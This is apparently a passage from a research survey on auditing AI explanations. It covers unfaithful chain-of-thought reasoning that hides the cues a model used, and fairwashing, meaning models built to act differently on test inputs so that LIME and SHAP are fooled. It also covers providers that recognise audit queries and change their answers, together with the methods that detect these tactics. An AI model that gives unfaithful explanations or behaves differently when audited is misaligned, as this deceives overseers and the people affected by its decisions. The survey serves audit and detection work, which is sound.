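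In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) looked for a gap between what a model represents and what it says. They gave seven open models 313 solvable maths problems and 1,102 versions made unsolvable by missing or contradictory information. One probe predicted whether the problem was solvable (scoring 0.66 to 0.87), and another predicted whether the model would say so (0.83 to 0.94). The two probes used clearly different directions. Warning a model that a problem might be unsolvable mostly changed the second probe's predictions. For Gemma 4 31B, a strong warning flipped only that probe's prediction in 55% of cases, and only the solvability probe's prediction in 8%.

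Xiros and colleagues also report that adding these directions to the activations can make models more likely to answer that an unsolvable problem has no solution. This is better evidence than the probes alone because it changes behaviour. But they trained the "knowledge" probe on whether each problem was actually solvable, so it may pick up traces of missing information that the model never treated as a sign of unsolvability. The lender would make the same mistake if it found traces of race in the activations and concluded that the model had recognised the applicant's race.

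### Unlearning a reasoning step

If a tester deletes a sentence from a chain of thought, the model can still reconstruct it from what it learned in training. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, avoid this problem by changing the model's weights. They train the model briefly to make one step of its reasoning less likely, then have it answer the question again without reasoning. They measure the step's importance by how much the probability of the original answer falls. For example, if unlearning "high card use predicts default" lowers the probability of a denial from 0.9 to 0.3, the step scores 0.6, which supports the explanation.

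This is informative only if the training removed that step and little else. Tutek and colleagues checked 20 other questions from the same dataset after each change, and on average at least 94.8% of the answers stayed the same. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by no more than 0.3 percentage points. Across four small models and four datasets, unlearning a step changed the answer in 22% to 71% of cases. In 12 of the 16 model and dataset combinations, it changed more answers than inserting a mistake into the written reasoning did, so tests that edit only the text may make reasoning look less faithful than it is.

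If the answer stays the same after unlearning, the explanation may be unfaithful. But the model may also have had another valid way to reach the answer, or the unlearning may have missed its target. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their rate as a lower bound on faithfulness.

A more serious gap for an audit is that the test doesn't check for reasons the model used but left unstated. It counts a whole chain of thought as faithful if unlearning *any* step changes the answer, so the lender's notice would pass because of the missed payment alone. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies the same rule to reasoning that had failed a hint test. Passing would show that the model relied on something in the reasoning, but the reasoning could still have omitted the hint.

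Testers can also use the method only when the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. That excludes difficult problems where writing out the steps changes the answer, which give defenders of chain of thought their strongest argument. The method also can't remove those of a lender's reasons that are in the loan application rather than the model's weights. An auditor could make the model unlearn the general link between missed payments and default, but not the fact that this applicant missed a payment.

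### Which steps look important, and which are

Readers are poor at picking out the reasoning steps that matter. In Tutek and colleagues' study, people's ratings of how well a step supported the answer correlated only weakly (0.15) with the step's measured importance.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether language models do any better as judges. They stopped a model after each step of its reasoning, had it continue 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. A step counted as consequential if it changed that rate by more than 10 percentage points. In one geometry problem, the model wrote in two separate steps that there might be an error somewhere. One step made no difference, while the other raised the rate from about 52% to 94%.

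In the main test, fewer than 2% of steps were consequential. The best judge without special training scored one ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Judges trained for the task got about halfway to that maximum when the model's answer was wrong, but only 10% to 20% of the way when it was right.

Du and colleagues also gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 moral questions, with and without a cue. With the cue, the share of answers that agreed with it rose from 37% to 95%, and the share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. In most of the cued responses, no single step made much difference to the answer, including any step that mentioned the cue, so a model can disclose a cue in reasoning that has little effect on its answer.

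A step with no measurable effect may still be needed, because a capable model might work out the same thing again if the step were missing. The method doesn't require the model's weights, but the tester must be able to restart the model partway through its reasoning. Testing one long response may take many thousands of continuations.

### Putting the computation into words

Activations are hard to interpret, so some researchers translate them into words. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, present a method called VERITAS, which links patterns of activity to words by estimating how activity at each layer affects what the model goes on to write. The researchers compared faithful and unfaithful reasoning about the same questions and found the words that best distinguished the two, such as "text", "provided" and "assess".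 A classifier then predicts whether new reasoning is faithful from the strength of the patterns linked to these words and how they change over the course of the reasoning.

VERITAS averaged a balanced accuracy (where 0.5 is guessing) of 0.75 with Qwen and 0.74 with Llama across five datasets. The best alternatives scored 0.66 and 0.64. Small language models that judged the text alone averaged 0.58 and 0.50, but a stronger judge might have narrowed the gap.

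The activations often came from a different model than the one that wrote the reasoning. The researchers fed finished text from many models, including closed ones such as GPT-4o-mini, into Qwen or Llama and recorded the activations there. This can reveal patterns in unfaithful text, but it can't show what happened inside GPT-4o-mini when it answered. In one dataset, reasoning counts as faithful if it acknowledges a hint. That acknowledgment is in the text itself, so the activations of a model reading the text might well reflect it.

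An auditor also couldn't tell from a word such as "assess" whether the lender's model had used a postcode. Wang, He and colleagues describe the output as a diagnostic tool, not the true explanation. A description of a model's activity is itself an explanation, so it needs to be tested too.

### Detection fails where models are wrong

Angdembay and colleagues compared these approaches most directly, using about 1,300 pieces of reasoning from four models. Experts had labelled each piece as faithful or unfaithful. Of the unfaithful ones, 69% led to wrong answers, so knowing only whether the answer was wrong predicted the label with a score of 0.70. None of the automatic tests they compared scored higher. The table shows the results separately for right and wrong answers.

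| Method | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Best automatic tests | 0.63 to 0.67 | No better than chance |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Probe on Llama | Not significant | 0.67 |
| Probe on Qwen | 0.70 | Not significant |

The automatic tests failed on mistaken decisions, which is where an auditor most needs to know whether an explanation is faithful. Probes helped, but only on the kind of answer, right or wrong, that they were trained on. On Llama's wrong answers, the probe's scores were almost unrelated to the judge's, and combining the two gave a modest improvement. This is some evidence that activations contain information that a reader of the text misses, though it comes from 144 cases in one model.

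Surprisingly, a standard test that deletes reasoning steps and measures the effect on the answer scored 0.35, meaning it tended to rate the *unfaithful* reasoning as more faithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has solved a problem can find the answer again when steps are missing, whereas deleting steps from a rationalisation changes the answer.

That is plausible, but the labels come from people who read the reasoning, and Jacovi and Goldberg warned against using human judgement to measure faithfulness. The experts could probably also see which answers were wrong. Angdembay and colleagues acknowledged this problem and repeated the deletion test with labels based on hints, and it again scored below chance. But in that experiment the faithful examples were problems the model could already solve, so deleting steps was always likely to have little effect. The result shows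 that the deletion test can't replace human labels. It is less clear whether the test or the labels come closer to measuring faithfulness.

The easiest way to get unfaithful examples for training a detector is to tell a model to justify a given answer. In the study, probes trained on such examples could detect them in all seven models tested, but failed to detect the unfaithful reasoning that the experts had labelled. Probes trained on hint cases did somewhat better, at least for Llama. A provider could report excellent results for a detector trained and tested only on staged examples.

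### From small open models to the lender's system

These studies examined the internal activity of models with between half a billion and 31 billion parameters, all with public weights. Angdembay and colleagues point out that outsiders can't probe closed models. The results might not carry over to the largest systems, since they differed even between two small models of similar size, Llama and Qwen. Probes worked on different cases in each, and when Wang, He and colleagues applied a classifier trained on Llama's activations to Qwen, it kept between 81% and 89% of its accuracy. An auditor should therefore train and check every tool on the system under audit rather than rely on a published score.

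The tools need checking for the same reason that removal tests did. Sun developed a framework for assessing whether faithfulness measures for chain of thought are reliable. An auditor who has the weights of the lender's model can also train a copy to rely on postcodes without mentioning them in its explanations, then check whether the tools detect this. A tool that misses the planted dependence is of no use for the audit. Even if a tool finds it, the tool may still miss a dependence that arose in ordinary training.

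### What access to the weights adds

The best first step in finding out whether the postcode matters is still to change it and run the application again, because an auditor needs only the outputs for that. In the patching example, the fall from 0.9 to 0.2 had already shown that the postcode affected the decision, and patching only located the activity involved.

Access to a model's weights helps most when an auditor can't isolate a factor by changing one part of the input. For example, a language model might infer an applicant's ethnicity from a combination of name, address and work history, and changing all three would alter much else about the application. An auditor with the weights could look for a direction inside the model that represents ethnicity, remove it, and compare the effect with that of removing random directions of the same size. If decisions changed only when the ethnicity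 direction was removed, the auditor could conclude that the model relied on something closely linked to ethnicity, and that an explanation citing only card use had left it out. An auditor with only the outputs might suspect this from a pattern of denials, but would find it much harder to rule out other differences between applicants as the cause.

With access to the weights, an auditor can also detect influences that don't change the decision. The refused applicant would still be denied without the flagged postcode, so an outsider who sees only approvals and denials would see no difference after changing it. An auditor who can run the model can see the probability of a denial fall when the postcode is changed. Before the model writes any reasoning, a probe that has proved reliable on the same model could also flag cases where a suspicious cue is likely to change the answer. The auditor could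 then test those cases instead of choosing them at random.

An auditor can therefore find quite strong evidence that an explanation omits a reason the model used, if removing that reason changes the answer and suitable control interventions don't. Evidence that the model used no other reason is much weaker, because it covers only the concepts the auditor looked for, in the places they looked, and a model can represent the same information in a form that the tools miss. Even with full access to the weights, an auditor can't yet certify that an explanation is complete.

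## How can an explanation hide a sensitive feature, and how can that be detected?

The explanations could have left out postcode without any intent to deceive, since they followed from ordinary choices such as which applicants to compare with. But a lender that knows its model depends on postcode, or on race itself, has a motive to hide this. Fairwashing means making an unfair model look fair by choosing or manipulating its explanations.

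### Models that treat test inputs differently

LIME and SHAP make altered copies of a person's record, and many of these copies describe impossible people. A program can easily learn to tell the impossible records from real ones, so a model could use race when it judges real people and switch to a harmless feature for the impossible records. Its decisions about real people would be biased, but an explanation based mainly on the impossible records would describe its use of the harmless feature.

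Suppose the lender's model adds 2 points for a flagged postcode only when a record looks real, and 10% of the altered copies look real. The postcode then adds an average of 0.2 points across the copies, while high card use still adds 1, so the explanation ranks the postcode last. Every real applicant from a flagged postcode still gets the full 2 points.

Slack and colleagues tested this weakness on data about 6,172 Florida defendants, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. For each dataset, they built a model that used only one sensitive feature. The defendant model, for example, rated every African-American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. They then made versions that switched to one or two harmless features whenever a record looked artificial. The table shows how often explanations stopped ranking the sensitive feature first.

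| Data | Only feature used on real records | LIME, one harmless feature | SHAP, one harmless feature | SHAP, two harmless features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | Race | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| Loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% | Not tested |

LIME almost completely failed to reveal the use of race. When two harmless features served as decoys, LIME ranked them in the top two places for nearly everyone, and it ranked race third about as often as any irrelevant feature. SHAP did somewhat better because its values must add up to the difference between the prediction and an average prediction, which tends to spread the credit over several features.

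The models designed to fool LIME made the same decisions as the original biased models on every held-out record. Those designed to fool SHAP agreed with the originals on 91% of defendants, 80% of loan applicants and 75% of communities, so they did not reproduce all of the discrimination. Even so, SHAP usually failed to give the top rank to the only feature behind the biased decisions, which makes it a weak check on discrimination.

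Adjusting the explanation methods' settings didn't help. LIME did no better with a different measure of distance. SHAP did no better with a larger or smaller set of reference records, and it did worse with a reference record of all zeros.

### Substitute models chosen to look fair

A company can also publish a simpler substitute for its model, like the surrogate that the law students found convincing in Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment. Many simple models may imitate the original about equally well, and some will look fairer than others.

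Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, searched for such models systematically. They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups in the share of people who get a favourable prediction. On US census data, a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 had a gap of 0.13 between men and women. The researchers found a short list of rules that agreed with the model on 90.8% of people but had a gap of 0.058. An auditing tool that ranks features by influence put gender second in the original model and last in the rule list.

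The result was weaker for predictions of reoffending. The gap between racial groups fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but the substitute agreed with the model on only 74.8% of people. An auditor could reasonably reject an explanation that is wrong about a quarter of the decisions. The census substitute would be harder to reject, because a simple model might differ from a complex one in 9% of cases even if nobody meant to deceive.

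Explaining one decision at a time made it easier to hide the gap between men and women. The researchers looked at 2,634 women who had received the unfavourable prediction and whose closest matches in the data showed such a gap. For each woman, they found a substitute that gave the same prediction and showed no gap. A company that answers complaints individually therefore has more room to mislead than one that must give everyone the same explanation.

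The 2019 substitutes matched the model's decisions slightly less often for new people. But Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that fair-looking substitutes can also rationalize later decisions about people outside the original group, and even decisions made by other models. Auditors therefore can't count on new cases to expose these substitutes.

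### Manipulated gradients

Gradient explanations rely on tiny changes to each feature, and some of those changes never happen to real people. If everyone pays 40% of their income in tax, no applicant's income rises while their tax stays the same. The model's behaviour in that situation affects the gradient without affecting any real decision.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a credit model that gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The paper adds tax as a feature and a term that is zero for everyone who pays the standard rate. The model makes exactly the same decisions, but its explanation points to income and tax instead of gender.

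They also prove a general result. Suppose real data vary in only *d* of the *D* directions in which an input could vary. Then for any classifier with bounded gradients, and any explanation that someone might want it to have, another classifier exists that gives the same output on all real data and has nearly the wanted explanation. After rescaling, the mean squared error between the two explanations is at most

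d / D.

If images with 1,000 pixels vary in only 20 directions, the error is at most 0.02. If a scoring model's features all vary independently, there are as many directions as features (*d* = *D*), and the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing.

The proof covers plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and one version of a method that passes credit backwards through a network's layers. It doesn't cover Shapley values, the best-known method based on axioms, and Anders and colleagues themselves propose a repair. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) therefore greatly overstates the theorem's scope when it describes the proof as showing that no post-hoc method based on axioms can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones.

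The researchers also demonstrated the weakness in practice by training image classifiers whose explanations showed the number 42 whatever was in the picture. The explanations had a similarity of about 0.8 to the intended image, where 1 means identical, and the classifiers' accuracy changed by only about 0.2%.

### True explanations chosen to flatter

An explanation can hide a sensitive feature without anyone tampering with the model or the method. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a refused applicant that they would have got the loan if they belonged to that group, or if they had twice the income. If both are true, the bank can give only the second explanation.

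Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, show how much choice a provider has in how to explain a decision. They found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person using an ordinary model of German credit data. The provider also chooses the explanation method, its settings, the reference records and the model itself. In one test, two models made the same prediction for 94% of patients in a diabetes dataset, but SHAP could give different explanations for the same prediction depending on the model.

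They distinguish between cooperative and adversarial situations. A developer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation. A bank that expects a complaint would prefer an explanation that gives the applicant nothing to contest, and it can often get one through choices that look normal. For instance, comparing each applicant with the average applicant is a standard method, but it also removes the postcode from the lender's notice.

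A lender can have an innocent reason for choosing a particular comparison, but not for building a model that behaves differently on test inputs. The applicant is equally uninformed whatever the lender's reason, and an auditor can't tell from the notice whether the lender chose the comparison because of its effect. It is therefore better to check whether the notice leaves out something that mattered than to look for proof of bad intent.

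Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so nobody can say which of two reasonable explanations is more correct. They seem right that there is no single true reason, but an auditor can still show that an explanation omits a feature that would have reversed the decision, even if there is no uniquely correct way to list the other features.

### Testing with realistic inputs

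If a model behaves differently on artificial records, the obvious remedy is to make the test records more realistic. In the lender example, postcode has a larger average effect than card use once more than half of the altered copies look real.

Experiments by Slack and colleagues support this. They varied how well the hidden program could separate real records from altered ones, measured by a score where 1 is perfect. When the program did badly, both explanation methods correctly ranked race as the most important feature for the defendants. LIME kept doing so until the score reached about 0.8, then failed abruptly. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but gradually, and only a very accurate program could hide race from it completely. An auditor's altered records therefore have to be realistic enough that a program trained to spot them often misclassifies them, but they don't have to be perfect.

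For gradients, Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the explanation that corresponds to changes seen in real data. In the credit example, the unmanipulated and manipulated models then have identical explanations. The researchers also trained models specifically to defeat this corrected method, and it was much harder to manipulate than ordinary gradients. Working out which changes are realistic is difficult. For one standard set of small photographs, it took four graphics processors about 48 hours, and the researchers expect it to be challenging and require a lot of computation for larger images.

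Realistic inputs also bring back two earlier problems, since they may restore a missing postcode or lead the explanation to credit features that the model never used. An auditor should therefore test any sensitive feature that appears in such an explanation, and shouldn't assume that the model ignores a feature because it doesn't appear.

### Combining LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP fail in different ways, so an auditor might hope to do better by using both. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) multiplied each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. They first repeated the experiment on Florida defendants and got nearly the same results as the original. Their combined method stayed more than 80% accurate until the score of the program that spots altered records reached about 0.75. Above that score, the method's accuracy declined gradually instead of collapsing.

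This is a modest gain, because the combined method starts to weaken at about the level of realism where LIME does. Chauhan and colleagues also tested it only against models designed to fool LIME or SHAP separately, and they acknowledge that they can't compare the methods fairly without a model designed to fool the combination.

Multiplying LIME and SHAP values also seems a poor way to combine them. In one example from the original experiment, LIME's value for race fell from −0.42 to 0, which makes the product 0 whatever the SHAP value is. A model that brings either value to 0 can therefore hide race from the combined score, even if the other method would have detected it.

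It would be safer to investigate any sensitive feature that either LIME or SHAP ranks highly. Slack and colleagues found that models designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so this rule would have caught them. Models designed to fool SHAP had varying success against LIME, so the rule is less dependable for those. It would also raise more false alarms, but testing the feature directly could settle most of them.

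### Comparing a substitute's errors across groups

A substitute that looks fairer than the original model must make different predictions for some people, and the pattern of those differences can expose it. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) uses this pattern to detect fairwashing.

Suppose a lender's model approves 70 of 100 applicants in group A and 50 of 100 in group B. A substitute approves 62 and 58, which shrinks the gap from 20 percentage points to 4. It could do this by denying 8 people in group A whom the model approved and approving 8 people in group B whom the model denied. The substitute then agrees with the model on 92% of each group, so a comparison of overall accuracy finds nothing. The auditor has to separate the two kinds of error:

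| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 92% | 92% |
| Model's approvals that the substitute also approves | 62 of 70 (89%) | 50 of 50 (100%) |
| Model's denials that the substitute approves | 0 of 30 (0%) | 8 of 50 (16%) |

All the errors in group A are denials, and all those in group B are approvals. The detection method, FRAUD-Detect, measures how much the two groups' patterns differ as a single number. In tests on income, reoffending and bank marketing data, that number could be more than 0.6 higher for a substitute chosen to look fair than for an honest one.

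The method needs only the substitute, people's records and the decisions they received, so a group of refused applicants could supply the data without the lender's cooperation. The researchers also considered a company that knows about the method and tries to avoid detection. To keep its substitutes' errors similar across groups, the company had to let them show a gap in outcomes of more than 10 percentage points, so they no longer looked fair.

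The same paper contains a result that is easy to misread as proof that detection is impossible. It concerns yes-or-no decisions, two groups, and fairness defined as equal approval rates. Let Δ be the model's gap in approval rates, T the share of the model's approvals that the substitute also approves, and F the share of the model's denials that the substitute approves. If T and F are the same in both groups, the substitute understates the gap by

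Δ × (1 + F − T).

With a gap of 20 points, T = 0.9 and F = 0.05, an honest substitute shows a gap of only 17 points. Only a perfect copy would show the full gap. The theorem therefore proves that imperfect substitutes make an unfair model look somewhat fairer, even when nobody intends it. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues also show that the two error rates are enough to detect any reduction in the gap beyond this unavoidable amount.

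The auditor still has to decide how large a difference in error rates is suspicious, since even honest substitutes won't have exactly equal rates. Knowing how fair a substitute could be made to look would help. In 2021, Aïvodji and colleagues suggested measuring the range of unfairness among all the substitutes that imitate a model well. If the range is wide, a fair-looking substitute is very weak evidence that the model is fair, though this doesn't show that the company chose its substitute dishonestly.

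### Checking explanations on real people only

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) presents a test called AXE that uses real people's records instead of artificial ones. To test an explanation of a model's decision about one person, AXE takes the features listed as most important and finds the people most similar to that person on those features alone. It then uses the model's decisions about them to predict the model's decision about the first person. If the explanation is good, the prediction should be accurate.

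The researchers tested AXE on the same three datasets and the same kind of manipulated models that had fooled LIME and SHAP. In all ten comparisons, AXE scored the explanation that named the sensitive feature above the one that named a harmless feature. The correct explanations scored 0.96 to 1.00, and the misleading ones 0.68 to 0.77. Two older tests, which alter either the important or the unimportant features and measure the effect on the output, failed in 3 and 7 of the ten comparisons, a combined error rate of 50%.

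The comparisons behind the perfect record were easy. Each model used exactly one feature to make decisions about real people, so that feature predicted its decisions almost perfectly. The researchers also wrote the competing explanations, and each named a single important feature. A real notice is more likely to name several true reasons and leave one out.

For example, AXE detects no problem with the lender's notice, because everyone with both a missed payment and high card use is denied, so those two features predict the refused applicant's denial perfectly. AXE does slightly better across all applicants. If the three marks occur independently at the rates used earlier, the missed payment and card use correctly predict 96.4% of decisions, while the missed payment and postcode predict 99.6%. The explanation that names the postcode would therefore score higher, but a score of 96.4% would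 hardly raise suspicion about the other one.

Proxies are another problem for AXE because it measures how well features predict decisions, not whether the model uses them. If nearly everyone in the flagged postcodes is of one race, an explanation that names race and one that names postcode will get almost the same score, whichever the model uses. AXE is therefore better at catching explanations that name irrelevant features than at determining which of two closely related features the model uses.

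### Catching selective counterfactuals

An auditor needs a rule for which counterfactual a provider should have given before it can say that the provider cherry-picked. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) uses the provider's own rule. For example, a lender that says it reports the counterfactual with the fewest changes has cherry-picked if it tells a woman to earn more and work two more years when changing only her gender would have been enough.

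One study tested how easily an auditor could detect a hidden sensitive feature when the provider shares its model, code and stated rule for choosing counterfactuals. In the study's example, the provider secretly avoided counterfactuals that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When it claimed to report the counterfactual closest to the person's actual record, the auditor could see that some were not the closest available. When it claimed to report the one with the fewest changes, the first ten cases looked fine, because a counterfactual that left the sensitive features alone often changed just as few features. Only 8 of the first 100 cases exposed the provider.

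If 8% of cases would reveal a problem, an auditor who checks ten at random has a 43% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and must check about 36 for a 95% chance of finding at least one such case. Even then, the provider may have picked its stated rule after seeing which rule made its explanations look legitimate.

Detection is harder when the auditor doesn't know the random settings that the provider used. The search program stops at the first counterfactual that works, so its results depend heavily on chance. Among 100 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the search could change sensitive features, the run that avoided them needed fewer changes on average in 25 pairs. An auditor who expects explanations that avoid sensitive features to be worse will therefore often be wrong.

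Hinns and colleagues also prove that an auditor who sees only the explanations cannot detect cherry-picking if the provider could have used any model, any explanation method and any rule for ranking explanations. The auditor can never rule out that the provider withheld a better explanation. In practice, auditors often know more. If the lender says its model is a simple weighted sum, for example, some combinations of counterfactuals are impossible, and reporting one would show that the lender's account is false.

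The researchers recommend that providers commit in advance to their methods, random settings and computing budget, preferably under an industry-wide standard. This would remove much of their freedom to choose which explanation to present. Repeating a provider's calculation is less useful, because it shows that the stated procedure could have produced the explanation, but not whether the provider tried others. To find out whether a sensitive feature mattered, an auditor with access to the model can ignore the feature ranking and check whether changing that feature alone reverses the decision.

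### Testing the decisions directly

Bordt and colleagues conclude that anyone who can run the model should ignore the provider's explanations and test its decisions. LIME's explanations made the biased model for Florida defendants look harmless, but counting its decisions by race would have exposed the bias.

Most discrimination is less extreme, and a count can't show what caused a gap. Two groups might have different approval rates because one group missed more payments. The auditor next takes real records, changes only the suspected feature, and sees which decisions change.

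At the rates used earlier, 18% of the lender's applicants have a missed payment but ordinary card use, and the decisions about them depend entirely on their postcode. An auditor who changed the postcode in 25 randomly chosen records would have a 99% chance of including at least one such applicant. The lender could not prevent this by choosing a different explanation, because the test doesn't use explanations.

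A model that can distinguish artificial records from real ones could still pass the test, so each changed record should closely resemble a real applicant's. If few changed records do, the auditor can compare decisions about real people who differ in postcode but are otherwise similar. Both tests also assume that the system being tested is the one that makes decisions about the public.

This lender's model doesn't take race as an input, so changing race would reveal nothing about it. The auditor has to know or guess which features act as proxies for race. If the model gets a little information about race from each of twenty features, changing any one of them may not reverse a single decision, and changing all twenty describes a different person. How much of the combined effect counts as an effect of race then depends on how race and those features are related in the population. Popoola and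 Sheppard argue that data about past cases can't settle such questions without assumptions about cause and effect.

Direct tests are the strongest method for a feature that the auditor can name and change. Explanations are still useful, although Bordt and colleagues suggest that direct tests make them useless. A refused applicant can't run the model and may need the stated reasons to find a mistake in their file. US law also requires those reasons to be accurate even if the model is fair, so an auditor has to check the notice as well as the decisions. A direct test can check both. If changing the postcode would have got an applicant the loan and the notice doesn't mention the postcode, the notice has left out a reason that mattered.

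## How can an auditor be sure of testing the system that the public gets?

Testing the lender's decisions directly is informative only if the auditor tests the model that decides real applications. Regulators usually announce their audits, and the test cases often go through a separate interface that the provider runs. A provider that recognises the test cases can answer them with a fairer model, or alter a few of the answers, while treating the public as before. This can deceive even an auditor who avoids manipulated explanations by looking only at decisions.

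### How few answers a provider has to change

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, worked out how many answers a provider would have to change to pass. Suppose an auditor sends the lender 400 applications, 200 from each of two groups, and allows a gap of at most 0.10 between the groups' approval rates. The model approves 140 people in group A (70%) and 118 in group B (59%), so the gap is 0.11 and the lender should fail. If it turns two of group B's denials into approvals, group B's rate becomes 60% and the lender passes. In general, the provider has to change at least

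m = (d − ε) × n_min

answers, rounded up, where d is the true gap, ε is the allowed gap and n_min is the size of the smaller group. If group B made up only 10% of the 400 applications, one changed answer would be enough.

A sample of 400 can't measure a gap to within 0.01, so an honest lender could pass or fail by that margin through luck. It is more worrying that a lender could hide even an excess of 0.10 by changing only 20 of the 400 answers.

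The auditor's simplest defence is to include some queries whose real answers it already knows, perhaps because someone got those answers through the public website. If the provider changes one of them, the auditor has caught it. With k verified queries among n, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

where q is the probability that the provider can't tell a verified query from the others. With n = 400, m = 2, k = 20 and q = 1, it is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5%. If the lender changes 20 answers, it rises to 64%. But to have a 95% chance of catching just two changes, the auditor would need verified answers to about 311 of the 400 queries, and would then hardly need the audit.

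### Meta's Ad Library

In December 2025, Reuters reported on internal Meta documents in an article that Carrier Management (2025) republished. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's Ad Library, a public, searchable database of the ads on its platforms, to see how well the company dealt with scam ads. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser.

According to the documents, Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam ads. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted ads that looked fraudulent, to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Within a few months, the searches turned up no scam ads for four days in a row. Japan did not impose the verification rule, and Meta added the method to a "general global playbook" for dealing with regulators elsewhere.

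Meta replied that this was not misleading, because it had removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. That is a fair answer about the deleted ads, since the search results were accurate and people in Japan no longer saw those ads. But the regulators were using a few searches to judge the whole platform, and Meta had removed scam ads more thoroughly from those results than from the rest of the platform. The results were therefore no longer a good guide to how many scam ads remained.

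### Comparing the audit with what the public sees

An auditor who suspects that a provider gives auditors special answers can compare them with the answers that ordinary users get. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that a second source is essential, because an auditor who has only the provider's audit interface can't distinguish a fair system from an unfair one whose answers the provider has adjusted to pass.

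The two sources rarely match perfectly. For example, the audit interface might ask for an applicant's sex while the public form asks only for a name, so the auditor has to guess the sex and will sometimes be wrong. The auditor therefore has to know how many mismatches to expect from an honest provider. Suppose matching errors affect 6% of cases. In 100 comparisons, an honest lender would produce about 6 mismatches, and would produce 11 or more only about 4% of the time. If the lender had changed 20% of its answers, the auditor would see about 24 mismatches. If it had changed only 2 answers in 400, the expected number would rise from 6 to 6.4, which is too small a difference to detect. Comparing the two sources can therefore reveal the large changes that a very unfair provider needs to make, but not small ones.

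Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with US census data. Their model predicted a high income for women 24% as often as for men, while the audit required at least 80%. The simulated provider could pass by changing about 32% of women's negative answers to positive ones. An auditor who guessed gender from first names, with 94.2% accuracy, detected the changes 70% of the time after cross-checking 127 queries from a total of 750. With about 340 cross-checks, detection was certain, but each cross-check left one fewer query for measuring the gap between women and men.

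The provider doesn't have to help with the comparison, but it must not recognise the auditor on the public side. The auditor also has to estimate the rate of matching errors from independent data, because a provider that supplied the figure could set it high enough to hide its own changes. To audit a lender, the auditor would probably need real applicants who agree to share the decisions they receive, because it can't easily send invented people through the public website.

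This kind of comparison would not have exposed what Meta did. Meta had deleted the ads from both the library and the platforms, so the two would have matched.

### Checking answers against the truth

An auditor who knows the right answers can also check for manipulation by counting the model's errors. Changing answers to look fair often makes them less accurate, so too many errors are suspicious. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves that this check fails if the provider knows which right answers the auditor has, because the provider can then pick answers that are both fair and accurate enough to pass. The auditor therefore needs a private set of labelled cases. But even a private set doesn't help if the right answers are themselves equally favourable to both groups, because making the model's answers fairer then also makes them more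 accurate.

Their experiments used census records from Minnesota and photographs of celebrities. Simulated providers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. The auditor flagged any provider that made more errors than the best model the researchers could train for the task. Audits ranged from 100 to 5,000 queries. When the task was as easy as recognising whether someone was smiling, larger audits reduced the gap a provider could hide to almost nothing. In the other three cases, some of the gap stayed hidden however many queries the auditor used, because even honest models made enough errors that a provider could manipulate some answers without being flagged.

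This method needs only answers from the provider, but it works poorly for auditing lenders. The right answer to a loan application is whether the applicant would repay, which nobody learns about people who were refused. An honest lender also makes many wrong predictions, so the auditor would have to tolerate a high error rate.

### Testing a sample that the provider chose

Sometimes the provider gives the auditor a sample of its past decisions instead of answering queries, and it can choose or alter records to make the sample look fair. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025) examined whether statistical tests could reveal this by comparing the sample with the full dataset. They ran seven tests on seven datasets and measured fairness by dividing the lower of two groups' rates of favourable outcomes by the higher. A ratio of at least 0.80 is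 a common requirement.

The table shows the true ratio in each dataset and the highest ratio that a manipulated sample achieved without failing any of the tests.

| Data | True ratio | Sample of 10% | Sample of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult dataset) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Income (newer census data) | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Moving house | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
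| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No gain |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

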